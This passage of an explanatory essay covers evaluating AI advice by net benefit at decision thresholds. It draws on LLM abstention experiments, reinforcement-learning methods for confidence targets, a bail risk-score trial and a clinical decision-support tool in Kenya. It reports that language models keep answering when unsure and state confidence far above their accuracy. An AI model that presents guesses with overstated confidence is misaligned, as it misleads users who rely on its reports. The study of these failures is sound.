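With no rule stated, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini. Per 100 questions, it got 4.6 more right but also 56 more wrong, so by the crossing formula for fixed advice, its net benefit is higher only at thresholds below 4.6/60.6, or about 8%. When both models were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, so its lower accuracy without a rule arose because it abstained more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

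### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. They tested four leading models in February 2026, using a consistency check. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

The table shows each model's average score without the check and then with it. In the "unstated" columns, the model saw only the question.

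| Model | Penalty 0, unstated | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy (first column) for all four models, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it even though it cut errors. With stated penalties, the check improved every score.

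This is good evidence for penalising errors, but weaker evidence for telling the model about the penalty. The check also improved every score in the second column, where the models weren't told that errors would be penalised. The improvement in the third column comes from a different method, because when the stated penalty was zero, the researchers used a check that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

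Comparing the second and fourth columns tests adaptation more directly, since the scoring is the same and only whether the model is told about it changes. Without the check, stating the penalty raised scores by 0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.13 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Grok 4.

The experiment also used thresholds of 75% and 90%. At these thresholds, as at 50%, the rubric gave partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. A correct answer scored 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original scoring, so the best strategy is the same. Kalai and colleagues found this version simpler to explain, and a small trial with penalties gave similar results.

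The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At both 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the check, so each model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the threshold. A person with either threshold would have done better with a system that always said "I don't know".

With no stated rule, Gemini 3 Pro got about 71 of every 100 questions right and 28 wrong. Withholding only five of those wrong answers, while keeping every right one, would have raised its accuracy on answered questions above 75%.

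### Whether models act on their confidence

A model can fail this test because its confidence doesn't match its accuracy, or because it answers even when its confidence is below the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried to separate these causes. They gave ten models questions from three benchmarks and stated a penalty of up to 100 points for each error, with 100 points corresponding to a threshold of 99%. Each model could answer or abstain, and had to report its confidence.

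Neither the models' confidence nor their decisions changed much as the penalty rose. Confidence should stay stable, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is true. But the models also kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the best choice given its own stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made little difference.

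Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves instead of using the models' own decisions, keeping an answer only if the stated confidence was at least t. The table shows the effect on Humanity's Last Exam at the high penalties. A correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. These scores are net benefit multiplied by 1 − t, which keeps the largest penalties from dominating the average.

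| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The improvements are large, but every score is still below zero. GPT-5-nano improved the most because its confidence was rarely above 91%, the lowest threshold in this group, so the rule made it abstain on nearly every question. Across the ten models, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points. The results for this benchmark therefore don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models often estimate their own uncertainty well, though they do support the conclusion that models fail to use those estimates.

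The claim is more convincing for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which the models were much better calibrated. The rule raised every model's average score across all penalties. GPT-5-nano went from 0.156 to 0.264 and GPT-5-mini from 0.252 to 0.320, both well above the score for always abstaining.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o and three other models first had to pick an answer, and the researchers measured confidence from the probability the model gave to its choice. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. A logistic regression predicted abstention from the earlier confidence and the difficulty of the question:

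log odds of abstaining = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty.

The model's implicit threshold is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. For a question of a given difficulty, this threshold is −(β₀ + β₂ × difficulty)/β₁. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the alternative explanations, such as a question's topic and wording.

The researchers also changed the internal activity of one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity on questions where it was confident, subtracted the average for questions where it was unsure, and added the difference while it processed new questions. This made it abstain less, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more. In a final experiment, the models changed how often they abstained when the instructions gave different confidence thresholds.

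Part of the disagreement comes from the instructions. In that final experiment, the models had to choose an answer, rate their confidence and compare it with a number in the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave the model only the points for each outcome, so it had to work out that a penalty of 9 means a threshold of 90%. They also asked for its "best answer", which may have discouraged abstention. In their earlier experiment, Kumaran and colleagues encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The implicit thresholds they found would probably be lower with a more neutral prompt.

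The studies also measured different things. A model can abstain mostly on the questions it is least sure about, as Kumaran and colleagues found, yet keep the same implicit threshold (the confidence below which it abstains) whatever penalty the user states. An evaluator can check both by recording the model's confidence on each question with no option to abstain, then asking the questions again with that option at several values of t. The implicit threshold should rise with t and, if the model is well calibrated, stay close to it. If the implicit threshold stays at 40% as t goes from 50% to 90%, the model is using its confidence to decide when to abstain but not adjusting to the stated threshold.

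If the model's stated confidence is well calibrated, software can prompt the model for its confidence and withhold any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold. This is simpler than getting the model to abstain. It needs no training beyond recalibration, and a single set of answers can serve users with different thresholds.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Developers can also train a model to abstain by rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones. Most methods use one fixed penalty, so the model learns one threshold, and a user with different values needs a different model. Wu and colleagues proposed Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT) in 2025 to teach a single model every threshold. They put a random value of t in each training prompt and used the scoring rule at the start of this section as the reward. The method failed, and the model's rate of wrong answers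 was much the same at every t. Wu and colleagues blamed noise from training on many thresholds at once, while other researchers suspected that a single model lacked the capacity to learn them all.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause. ERT used a common training algorithm, GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them. It strengthens or weakens each response according to its advantage:

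advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model responds to one question eight times. It abstains six times and answers wrongly twice. The penalty for each wrong answer is 1 point at t = 50% and 9 points at t = 90%.

| | Abstention, t = 50% | Wrong answer, t = 50% | Abstention, t = 90% | Wrong answer, t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | −9 |
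| Advantage in GRPO | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Advantage without the division | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.25 | −6.75 |

When a group has only two kinds of outcome, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger penalty, so the model gets the same training signal at both thresholds. If all the responses have the same outcome, there is no signal. Only groups with correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference between thresholds, and these were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't fix the problem.

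RLEC, the remedy He and colleagues propose, leaves out the division. The penalty grows without limit as t approaches 100%, so without the division a few groups with high thresholds can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards at a given threshold by (1 − t)^b. With b = 0 the rewards don't change, and with b = 1 a correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change when answering has the higher expected reward, so the model should still answer only when q is greater than t. During training, b rises steadily from 0 to 1, which gives a strong signal early and more stability later.

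When the researchers put the division back, the model again behaved almost identically at thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%. The gradual change in b seems less important. Keeping b at 0 made training more erratic, but the resulting model scored slightly better on average in the final tests, though it was slightly less accurate when it had to answer everything. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

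RLEC was tested on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Results for ERT and a fixed-penalty method hardly changed.

Accuracy of 81% is still well short of 90%. To see how this affects users, an evaluator can take the replies given under each stated threshold and score them at both thresholds. The figures below are net benefit per 1,000 questions, calculated from those rounded averages.

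| Threshold stated to the model | Net benefit for a person with t = 10% | For a person with t = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 522 | −1,782 |
| 90% | 402 | −459 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 |

If a model adapts to a stated threshold, its replies under a person's own threshold should have a higher net benefit for that person than its other replies. RLEC passes this test in both columns. A model that only became more cautious whenever a prompt mentioned a penalty would not reliably pass, because its replies would be much the same whatever the number was. But adapting isn't enough to make the model useful. For a person with a threshold of 90%, stating that threshold in the prompt cuts the loss by about three quarters, but ignoring the model would still be better.

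A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, came much closer. Across all questions, its accuracy fell short of the stated threshold by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. The shortfall was much larger on difficult questions, averaging 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised set of SimpleQA questions, and 21 points on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. Easier mathematics and science questions offset these shortfalls in the overall average. Users who mostly ask about obscure facts would get far less reliable answers than the overall figure suggests, so evaluators should check each type of question separately.

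He et al. also compared RLEC with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence and leaves the decision to an external rule. Averaged over all thresholds and questions, RLCR scored higher with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214), and RLEC did with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236). RLCR's reward includes the Brier score, so its training gives every threshold equal weight.

RLCR gave its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, while RLEC responded to much smaller changes in the threshold. On competition mathematics, raising RLEC's threshold at first removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. But an evaluator has to run RLEC again for each threshold, whereas one run of RLCR gives a whole decision curve. RLCR's stated probability also lets a person reconsider the same answer if their threshold changes.

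### Scores with a fixed penalty

Some benchmarks penalise errors but use the same penalty for everyone. According to Kalai and colleagues, the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. The main index of AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the same weights. Both scores measure net benefit at a threshold of 50%.

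That is usually more sensible than accuracy's threshold of zero, but it can hide large differences. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience in April 2026, at 57%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining. Overall, it gave about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions. The table compares it with an invented model that answers fewer questions correctly and abstains much more.

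| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score at t = 20% | At t = 50% | At t = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (approximate) | 57 | 38 | 47.5 | 19 | −57 |
| Cautious model (invented) | 25 | 6 | 23.5 | 19 | 7 |

The index rates the two as equal. Someone who wants ideas and will check them might have a threshold of 20% and should choose GPT-5.5. Someone who will rely on the answers without checking them might have a threshold of 75%, at which GPT-5.5 is much worse than having no model.

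A fixed penalty is useful because it gives a single ranking and can measure how a model behaves when nobody has told it how bad an error would be. If the benchmark also publishes the shares of correct and wrong answers, readers can recalculate the score for their own threshold, as in the table. But they can't learn whether GPT-5.5 would have withheld its doubtful answers if the question had stated a threshold of 75%.

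### When users don't state a threshold

Few people tell a chatbot to answer only above a certain probability of being correct. Kalai and colleagues accept this objection and say that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. A good result with open rubrics shows that a model can adapt to a stated threshold, but not what it will do when a user simply asks a question.

A model can behave very differently with and without a stated threshold. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions when given no rule and on 1.5% when told that wrong answers carried no penalty. A developer could also train a model to follow stated thresholds perfectly but still guess when none is stated.

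General guidance from developers doesn't determine what the default threshold should be. OpenAI's published principles for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking leaves out how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it is consistent with every threshold between 0% and 100%.

In many products, someone other than the user can state the threshold. For instance, a company that offers a legal research tool could include one in the instructions its software sends with every question. Open rubrics are a realistic test for such products if the company has some basis for its choice. The threshold would then be a policy shared by all users, with the same drawback as a telephone service's single cutoff for all callers.

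A model could also infer the stakes from the question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. They suggest that tests could leave the penalty unstated and set it to suit each question, but acknowledge that judging the harms is difficult. People who disagree about thresholds would also disagree about those penalties. An evaluator can avoid most of that dispute by testing only whether a model is more willing to guess when a wrong answer would do less harm. For example, a model that is equally unsure about an acronym and a load limit should be more willing to guess at the acronym. Few people would object to that requirement, whatever their thresholds.

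A model can also express doubt without abstaining. A reply that begins "I would guess" gives the user an answer along with a warning, and a person with a low threshold may find it more useful than no answer. The scoring rule has no category for such replies. Counting them as ordinary answers penalises a useful warning, but counting them as abstentions ignores the risk that people will overlook it. Asking the model for a probability avoids this choice, but it tests a kind of reply that users rarely see.

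Evaluators should therefore run each question with and without a stated threshold. They can score the default replies, those given without a stated threshold, as fixed advice at several thresholds, and use the other replies to see how much the model changes its advice when a threshold is stated. For a consumer chatbot, the default results deserve more weight because they describe the answers nearly all its users will get.

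## Measuring the decisions people make with the advice

Advice with a high net benefit does no good if people ignore it. Some users misread advice or follow it when it is wrong, and others would have made the right decision alone. To find out what a system adds, an evaluator can compare three sets of decisions: those users make without the system ("person alone"), those they make after seeing its recommendation ("person with AI"), and those that would result if they always followed the recommendation ("AI alone").

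Each produces its own true and false positives, so each has its own net benefit. The net benefit of giving people the advice is

net benefit of person with AI − net benefit of person alone.

A decision curve drawn from test data usually compares the AI alone with the two default policies, but most people follow neither policy when they don't have an AI to ask.

### When good advice changes nothing

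Suppose again that 1,000 people have abdominal pain and 100 of them need urgent care. Without advice, 70 of those 100 would seek it, along with 60 people who don't need it. System B, from the first section, would recommend urgent care to 90 people who need it and 130 who don't. The invented counts below show how often the people and the system agree.

| Person's own plan | System's advice | Need urgent care | Don't need it |
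|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | 65 | 20 |
| Go | Wait | 5 | 40 |
| Wait | Go | 25 | 110 |
| Wait | Wait | 5 | 730 |

At a threshold of 10%, System B's advice has a net benefit of 75.6 per 1,000, while both defaults score zero. But people deciding without it already achieve 63.3, so the advice would add only 12.2 even if everyone followed it. Most of the possible gain comes from the 25 people who have an emergency, plan to wait and receive a correct warning. The next table shows the results of different reactions to the advice.

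| How people decide | Emergencies sent to urgent care | Needless visits | Net benefit per 1,000 at t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70 | 60 | 63.3 |
| Obey the system (AI alone) | 90 | 130 | 75.6 |
| See the advice but keep to their own plans | 70 | 60 | 63.3 |
| Accept reassurance but reject warnings | 65 | 20 | 62.8 |
| Accept 15 correct warnings and 10 false ones, and ignore reassurance | 85 | 70 | 77.2 |

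If people reject the correct warnings along with the false ones, the advice adds no benefit. If they also decide not to go because of the system's advice, it does slight harm, because five people with emergencies now stay at home. In the last row, people with AI do better than either the people or the system alone, because they recognise most of the false warnings. The system's error rates are the same in every row, so they don't predict how people will react.

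### The Dane County bail trial

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how a risk score affected bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or sets cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age, criminal history and the current charge to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The PSA is much simpler than a language model, but measuring its effect on decisions raises the same problems.

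From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners saw the PSA in a randomly selected half of hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. A positive case is a person who would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. Setting bail for anyone else is a false positive, and releasing someone who then commits a new crime is a false negative.

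Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives the number of hearings with each combination of recommendation and decision:

| PSA recommendation | Commissioner's decision | PSA hidden (943 hearings) | PSA shown (948 hearings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | 543 |
| Bail | Release | 195 | 162 |
| Release | Bail | 89 | 70 |
| Bail | Bail | 149 | 173 |

Commissioners disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of hearings when they couldn't see it and 24.5% when they could. Seeing the recommendations therefore had some influence, but commissioners still overruled about a quarter of them. When commissioners and the PSA disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. Commissioners set bail in about 25% of hearings whether or not they could see the PSA.

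Showing the PSA had no statistically significant effect on false positives, false negatives or the overall error rate. The same was true when the researchers looked separately at men, women, white people and non-white people. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, so a large improvement is unlikely.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues had already published results for the full trial in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They reported that commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58% when the commissioner didn't. Yet 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed a new crime, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail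 and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

Other courts have seen similar results. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, judges frequently ignore such tools, so the tools have done little to reduce cash bail and detention. But ignored advice can't fully explain the results in Dane County. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people, and that bail rarely deterred anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail.

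### Outcomes that nobody observes

If a commissioner releases someone on a signature bond, court records show whether that person commits a new crime. If the commissioner sets bail instead, nobody can know what the person would have done on a signature bond. Because of this problem, which statisticians call the selective labels problem, researchers in Dane County can count the true and false negatives but not the true and false positives.

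Randomisation solves part of the problem. Since chance determined which hearings included the PSA, the hearings with and without it should have the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released, apart from sampling error. Each of these people is either a true negative or a false positive, so if showing the PSA raises the share of true negatives, it must lower the share of false positives by the same amount.

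In an invented example, each group has 1,000 hearings:

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime (false negatives) | 190 | 180 |
| Released, no new crime (true negatives) | 560 | 565 |
| Bail, outcome on release unknown | 250 | 255 |

Showing the PSA prevents ten false negatives. It also adds five true negatives, so there must be five fewer false positives among the people given bail, even though nobody can say which people they are. The gain in net benefit is 10 + 5w per 1,000. In general,

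gain in net benefit = fall in false negatives + w × rise in true negatives,

with both changes expressed as shares of all cases. The *PNAS* paper prints one line of its derivation with the sign reversed, but its final formula agrees with this one.

Researchers running a bail trial can get the same result by measuring Rousson and Zumbrunn's net benefit for the untreated in each group and multiplying the difference by w.

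Which outcomes go unobserved depends on the decision. In a trial of biopsy advice, researchers may learn who has cancer only among the men who have a biopsy. They can still calculate ordinary net benefit directly for each group, because it requires only true and false positives. A trial of urgent care advice could observe most outcomes if it followed up everyone, including those who stayed at home.

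The bail calculation assumes that showing the PSA affects an arrested person's behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. This may not be strictly true, since the prosecution and defence lawyers saw the PSA too, and a lawyer could have warned a client about a high score. The calculation also assumes that seeing the PSA in one hearing doesn't change a commissioner's decisions in later hearings without it. If commissioners learned from the PSA and applied the lessons in those hearings too, the trial would underestimate its effect.

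### Whether the score would do better alone

The PSA never made the final decision in this trial, so researchers can't measure exactly how many errors it would make alone. But they can narrow the range of possible numbers by dividing the hearings into groups.

When the PSA and the commissioner agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the comparison between them isn't affected. When the PSA recommends bail and the commissioner releases the person, the outcome is known. That leaves the hearings where the commissioner set bail and the PSA would have released the person, which made up 9.4% of hearings in the group without the PSA. If all of these people would have committed new crimes, following the PSA would have turned 9.4% of all cases from true positives into false negatives. If none of them would have, it would have turned the same 9.4% from false positives into true negatives.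 The difference in net benefit between these two extremes is

(1 + w) × 9.4% of cases.

The other group narrows the range because the two groups should contain similar people, and commissioners who saw the PSA set bail against its advice in only 7.4% of hearings. When both errors count equally (w = 1), the uncertainty is therefore at most about 15 percentage points, before allowing for sampling error.

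These limits were narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would set bail needlessly more often than commissioners do. The difference in false negatives was not statistically significant. Which of the two makes better decisions depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a missed offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how large w must be before the evidence clearly favours the commissioner alone:

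| Outcome to prevent | Harm-benefit ratio (w) | Threshold (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 1.63 or more | 62% or more |
| Any new crime | 1.78 or more | 64% or more |
| New violent crime | 0.35 or more | 26% or more |

Below these values, the trial results don't show which is better. The evidence did not clearly favour the PSA alone at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues summarise this as favouring human decisions when a false positive is about as bad as a false negative or worse. That is slightly too strong for new crime in general, where the result is still ambiguous if the two errors are considered equally bad.

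The low deterrent effect of bail strengthens the case for the commissioner. Around a quarter of the people in the trial committed a new crime, but bail may have been able to deter only about 5% of everyone in the trial. If bail prevents roughly one in five of the crimes people would otherwise commit on release, each true positive is worth about a fifth as much as a crime prevented. A person who considers needless bail as bad as one crime would then have a w of about 5 instead of 1, well inside the range that favours the commissioner. This estimate is rough and ignores the burden of bail on people who reoffend anyway.

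Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method accounts only for what would happen on release. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes scores that also account for what would happen if the decision-maker intervened. Applying these scores to the same trial led to substantively different conclusions about which policies work best.

Evaluators can apply the method of bounding the unknown outcomes to any system that makes a recommendation for every past case. The researchers gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and asked it to choose between release and bail. It would have set unnecessary bail more often than the commissioners did. Evaluators could screen a newer model on the same records before asking a court to try it.

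They could also look for cases where advice helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that commissioners should see the PSA only for people with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violent crime. Even then, the error rate would fall by only about one percentage point.

### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

The most detailed evidence about clinicians in this area comes from AI Consult, a tool used in clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and points out possible mistakes. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, report that it gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters and that clinicians at least partly adopted 59% of those recommendations.

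The figures come from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), in which a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics between July and September 2024. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the clinicians' final notes. The study was a review of past records, although Sivanathan and colleagues call it prospective. They add that follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

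The panel also judged that the tool had fully removed a risk in the clinician's first draft in 118 encounters. If that count is right, the tool did more good than harm as long as adopting a harmful recommendation is less than 118/67, or about 1.8, times as bad as leaving an existing risk in place. But the paper's abstract also gives the share of corrected risks as 12.1% of the 552 amended records, which is 67, not 118. If only 67 corrections reached the final notes, the limit falls to 1.0. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show what the clinicians would have written if they had never used the tool.

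Two other studies compared clinicians with and without AI advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Its authors include staff from Penda Health and from OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

The second was a 2025 randomised trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician couldn't realistically switch between the two ways of working. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

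Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw difference. It was needed because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

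Reviewers of the notes were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had used AI. An evaluator who looked only at these ratings would have expected a clearer benefit for patients than the trial found. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which may have left less room for improvement. The trial was also too small to detect modest effects.

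Clinicians often failed to follow good advice. The researchers reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. A panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their choice unjustified in 716 cases. These totals imply that in at least 439 cases, a clinician didn't fully follow safe advice and, in the panel's view, had no good reason.

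The trial doesn't provide enough information to calculate net benefit. An unnecessary antibiotic, for instance, usually won't cause treatment failure within two weeks, so that outcome wouldn't reveal the error. The researchers did check whether clinicians correctly gave or withheld antibiotics for patients with fever. Clinicians were correct for 42% of these patients in the AI group and 46% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these figures don't separate needless prescriptions from missed ones, so readers can't weigh the two errors differently.

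### Advice to the public

Members of the public may have even more difficulty using a model's knowledge. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 1,298 people who worked through medical scenarios. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers gave them the full description. People using the same models identified it in less than 34.5% of scenarios, no better than a control group without AI. Often a model mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but the person left it out of their final answer.

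These models are well behind current ones, but a better model won't necessarily remove the gap, because people still have to describe the right symptoms, notice the important part of a reply and believe it. The comparison is also about naming a condition, so it doesn't show how many people would have sought urgent care needlessly or stayed at home when they shouldn't. Researchers could count both errors in the benchmark triage tests described earlier, but no patient acted on the advice.

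AI alone tends to do better than people with AI across many kinds of decisions, according to *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't*, a Neuroscience News report on a large meta-analysis. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) considers whether this is partly due to how researchers design the experiments. People learn when to trust advice by finding out whether it was right, which they can't do in a study that gives no feedback.

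A trial should give participants the same feedback they would get in ordinary use, even if it is incomplete. A commissioner who sets bail needlessly never learns that it was unnecessary, whereas one who releases someone may hear about it if that person commits a new crime. Commissioners could then learn from experience to trust harsh recommendations too much.

### Using a trial and a curve together

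Only a trial can measure how people respond to advice, but readers can apply their own values to its results. In the last row of the invented example, advice leads 15 more people with emergencies to seek care and causes 10 more needless visits. Net benefit rises when w is below 15/10, so the advice is worth giving to a group that behaves this way if the reader's threshold is below 60%. Trials should therefore report both changes, with intervals.

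Combining people with different values can hide a benefit, however. Suppose a trial includes 500 cautious people and 500 who strongly dislike needless visits, and each person tells the system their threshold. The advice might then have these effects:

| Group | Threshold | Change in emergencies sent to urgent care | Change in needless visits | Gain in net benefit (in true positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
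| Cautious | 5% | +6 | +50 | 3.4 |
| Reluctant | 40% | −6 | −50 | 27.3 |
| Both together | | 0 | 0 | |

Both groups are better off by their own standards, but the totals don't change, so researchers who reported only totals would conclude that the advice had no effect. To detect the benefit, researchers should ask participants for their thresholds before randomisation, then report the counts separately for people with low and high thresholds. Asking afterwards would be less reliable, because the advice might have changed the answers.

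Trials are also slow. The Kenyan trial tested a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for that moment. An evaluator can draw a decision curve for a new model within days and reject the model if it does badly at the relevant thresholds. If the model is promising, the evaluator could make a rough forecast by assuming that people will accept the same shares of correct and false warnings as in the last trial. This assumption becomes less reliable as the advice changes. For example, a model that explains its warnings more persuasively may also convince more people to act on the false ones.

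## Value differences that a single threshold cannot express

Even if a trial recorded every participant's threshold, it would miss some of what they care about. A threshold gives only the ratio between the harm of a needless action and the benefit of a needed one. That ratio is enough to evaluate advice for a population if:

- there are only two possible actions,
- one outcome determines which action was right,
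- everyone correctly told to act benefits equally, and
- the total harm is the sum of the harms to each person.

Each assumption fails in some ordinary cases. Sometimes the failure doesn't affect which system is best, and sometimes it reverses the ranking.

### More than two actions, more than one outcome

Doctors often have several options. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, give the example of QRISK, a score for the risk of cardiovascular disease. A doctor might use it to decide on lifestyle advice, a stop-smoking programme, statins, blood pressure drugs and closer monitoring. Each has its own threshold, so net benefit at the threshold for statins measures the score's value for only one of these decisions.

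Sometimes the best action is to ask a question. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that it reached its peak within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The tool doesn't ask, and recommends routine follow-up. In a test they cite of 1,000 simulated headache consultations, models indicated that they couldn't yet decide in 5.2% of cases when the history was complete, and in only 13.8% when it contained a fifth of the information. Net benefit would count a missed bleed as a false negative and give it the same score whether or not the tool had asked every relevant question.

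A single outcome can also combine conditions that differ greatly in severity. Suppose 100 people need urgent care, 10 for a brain haemorrhage and 90 for a kidney infection. System C catches 8 haemorrhages and 30 infections, while System D catches 2 haemorrhages and 36 infections. Each has 38 true positives, so if they raise the same number of false alarms, their net benefit is the same at every threshold. But if catching one haemorrhage is worth as much as catching ten infections, C's true positives are worth as much as catching 110 infections, and D's as much as catching 56. Counting true positives separately for each condition would show this difference.

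### Equal thresholds, unequal stakes

People with the same condition can also have different amounts at stake. In this invented example, a frail person and a healthy one are deciding whether to go to urgent care for abdominal pain. The frail person has more to lose from both a missed emergency and a needless night in hospital. The net benefit is calculated from the example system introduced earlier, which had 77 true positives and 268 false positives per 1,000 people at a threshold of 10%.

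| | Healthy person | Frail person |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a needed visit (B) | 9 days of good health | 90 days |
| Harm of a needless visit (H) | 1 day | 10 days |
| Threshold (t) | 10% | 10% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 such people | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Days gained per 1,000 such people | 425 | 4,250 |

The advice is worth ten times as much to the frail person, although the thresholds and net benefits are identical. If each person is choosing between two systems that have no downside to use, the same one will be better for both. The difference in value matters when getting the advice has a downside. If the system needed a scan that was as bad for each person as losing half a day, 1,000 healthy people would lose 500 days to gain 425, while 1,000 frail people would still gain 3,750 days overall.

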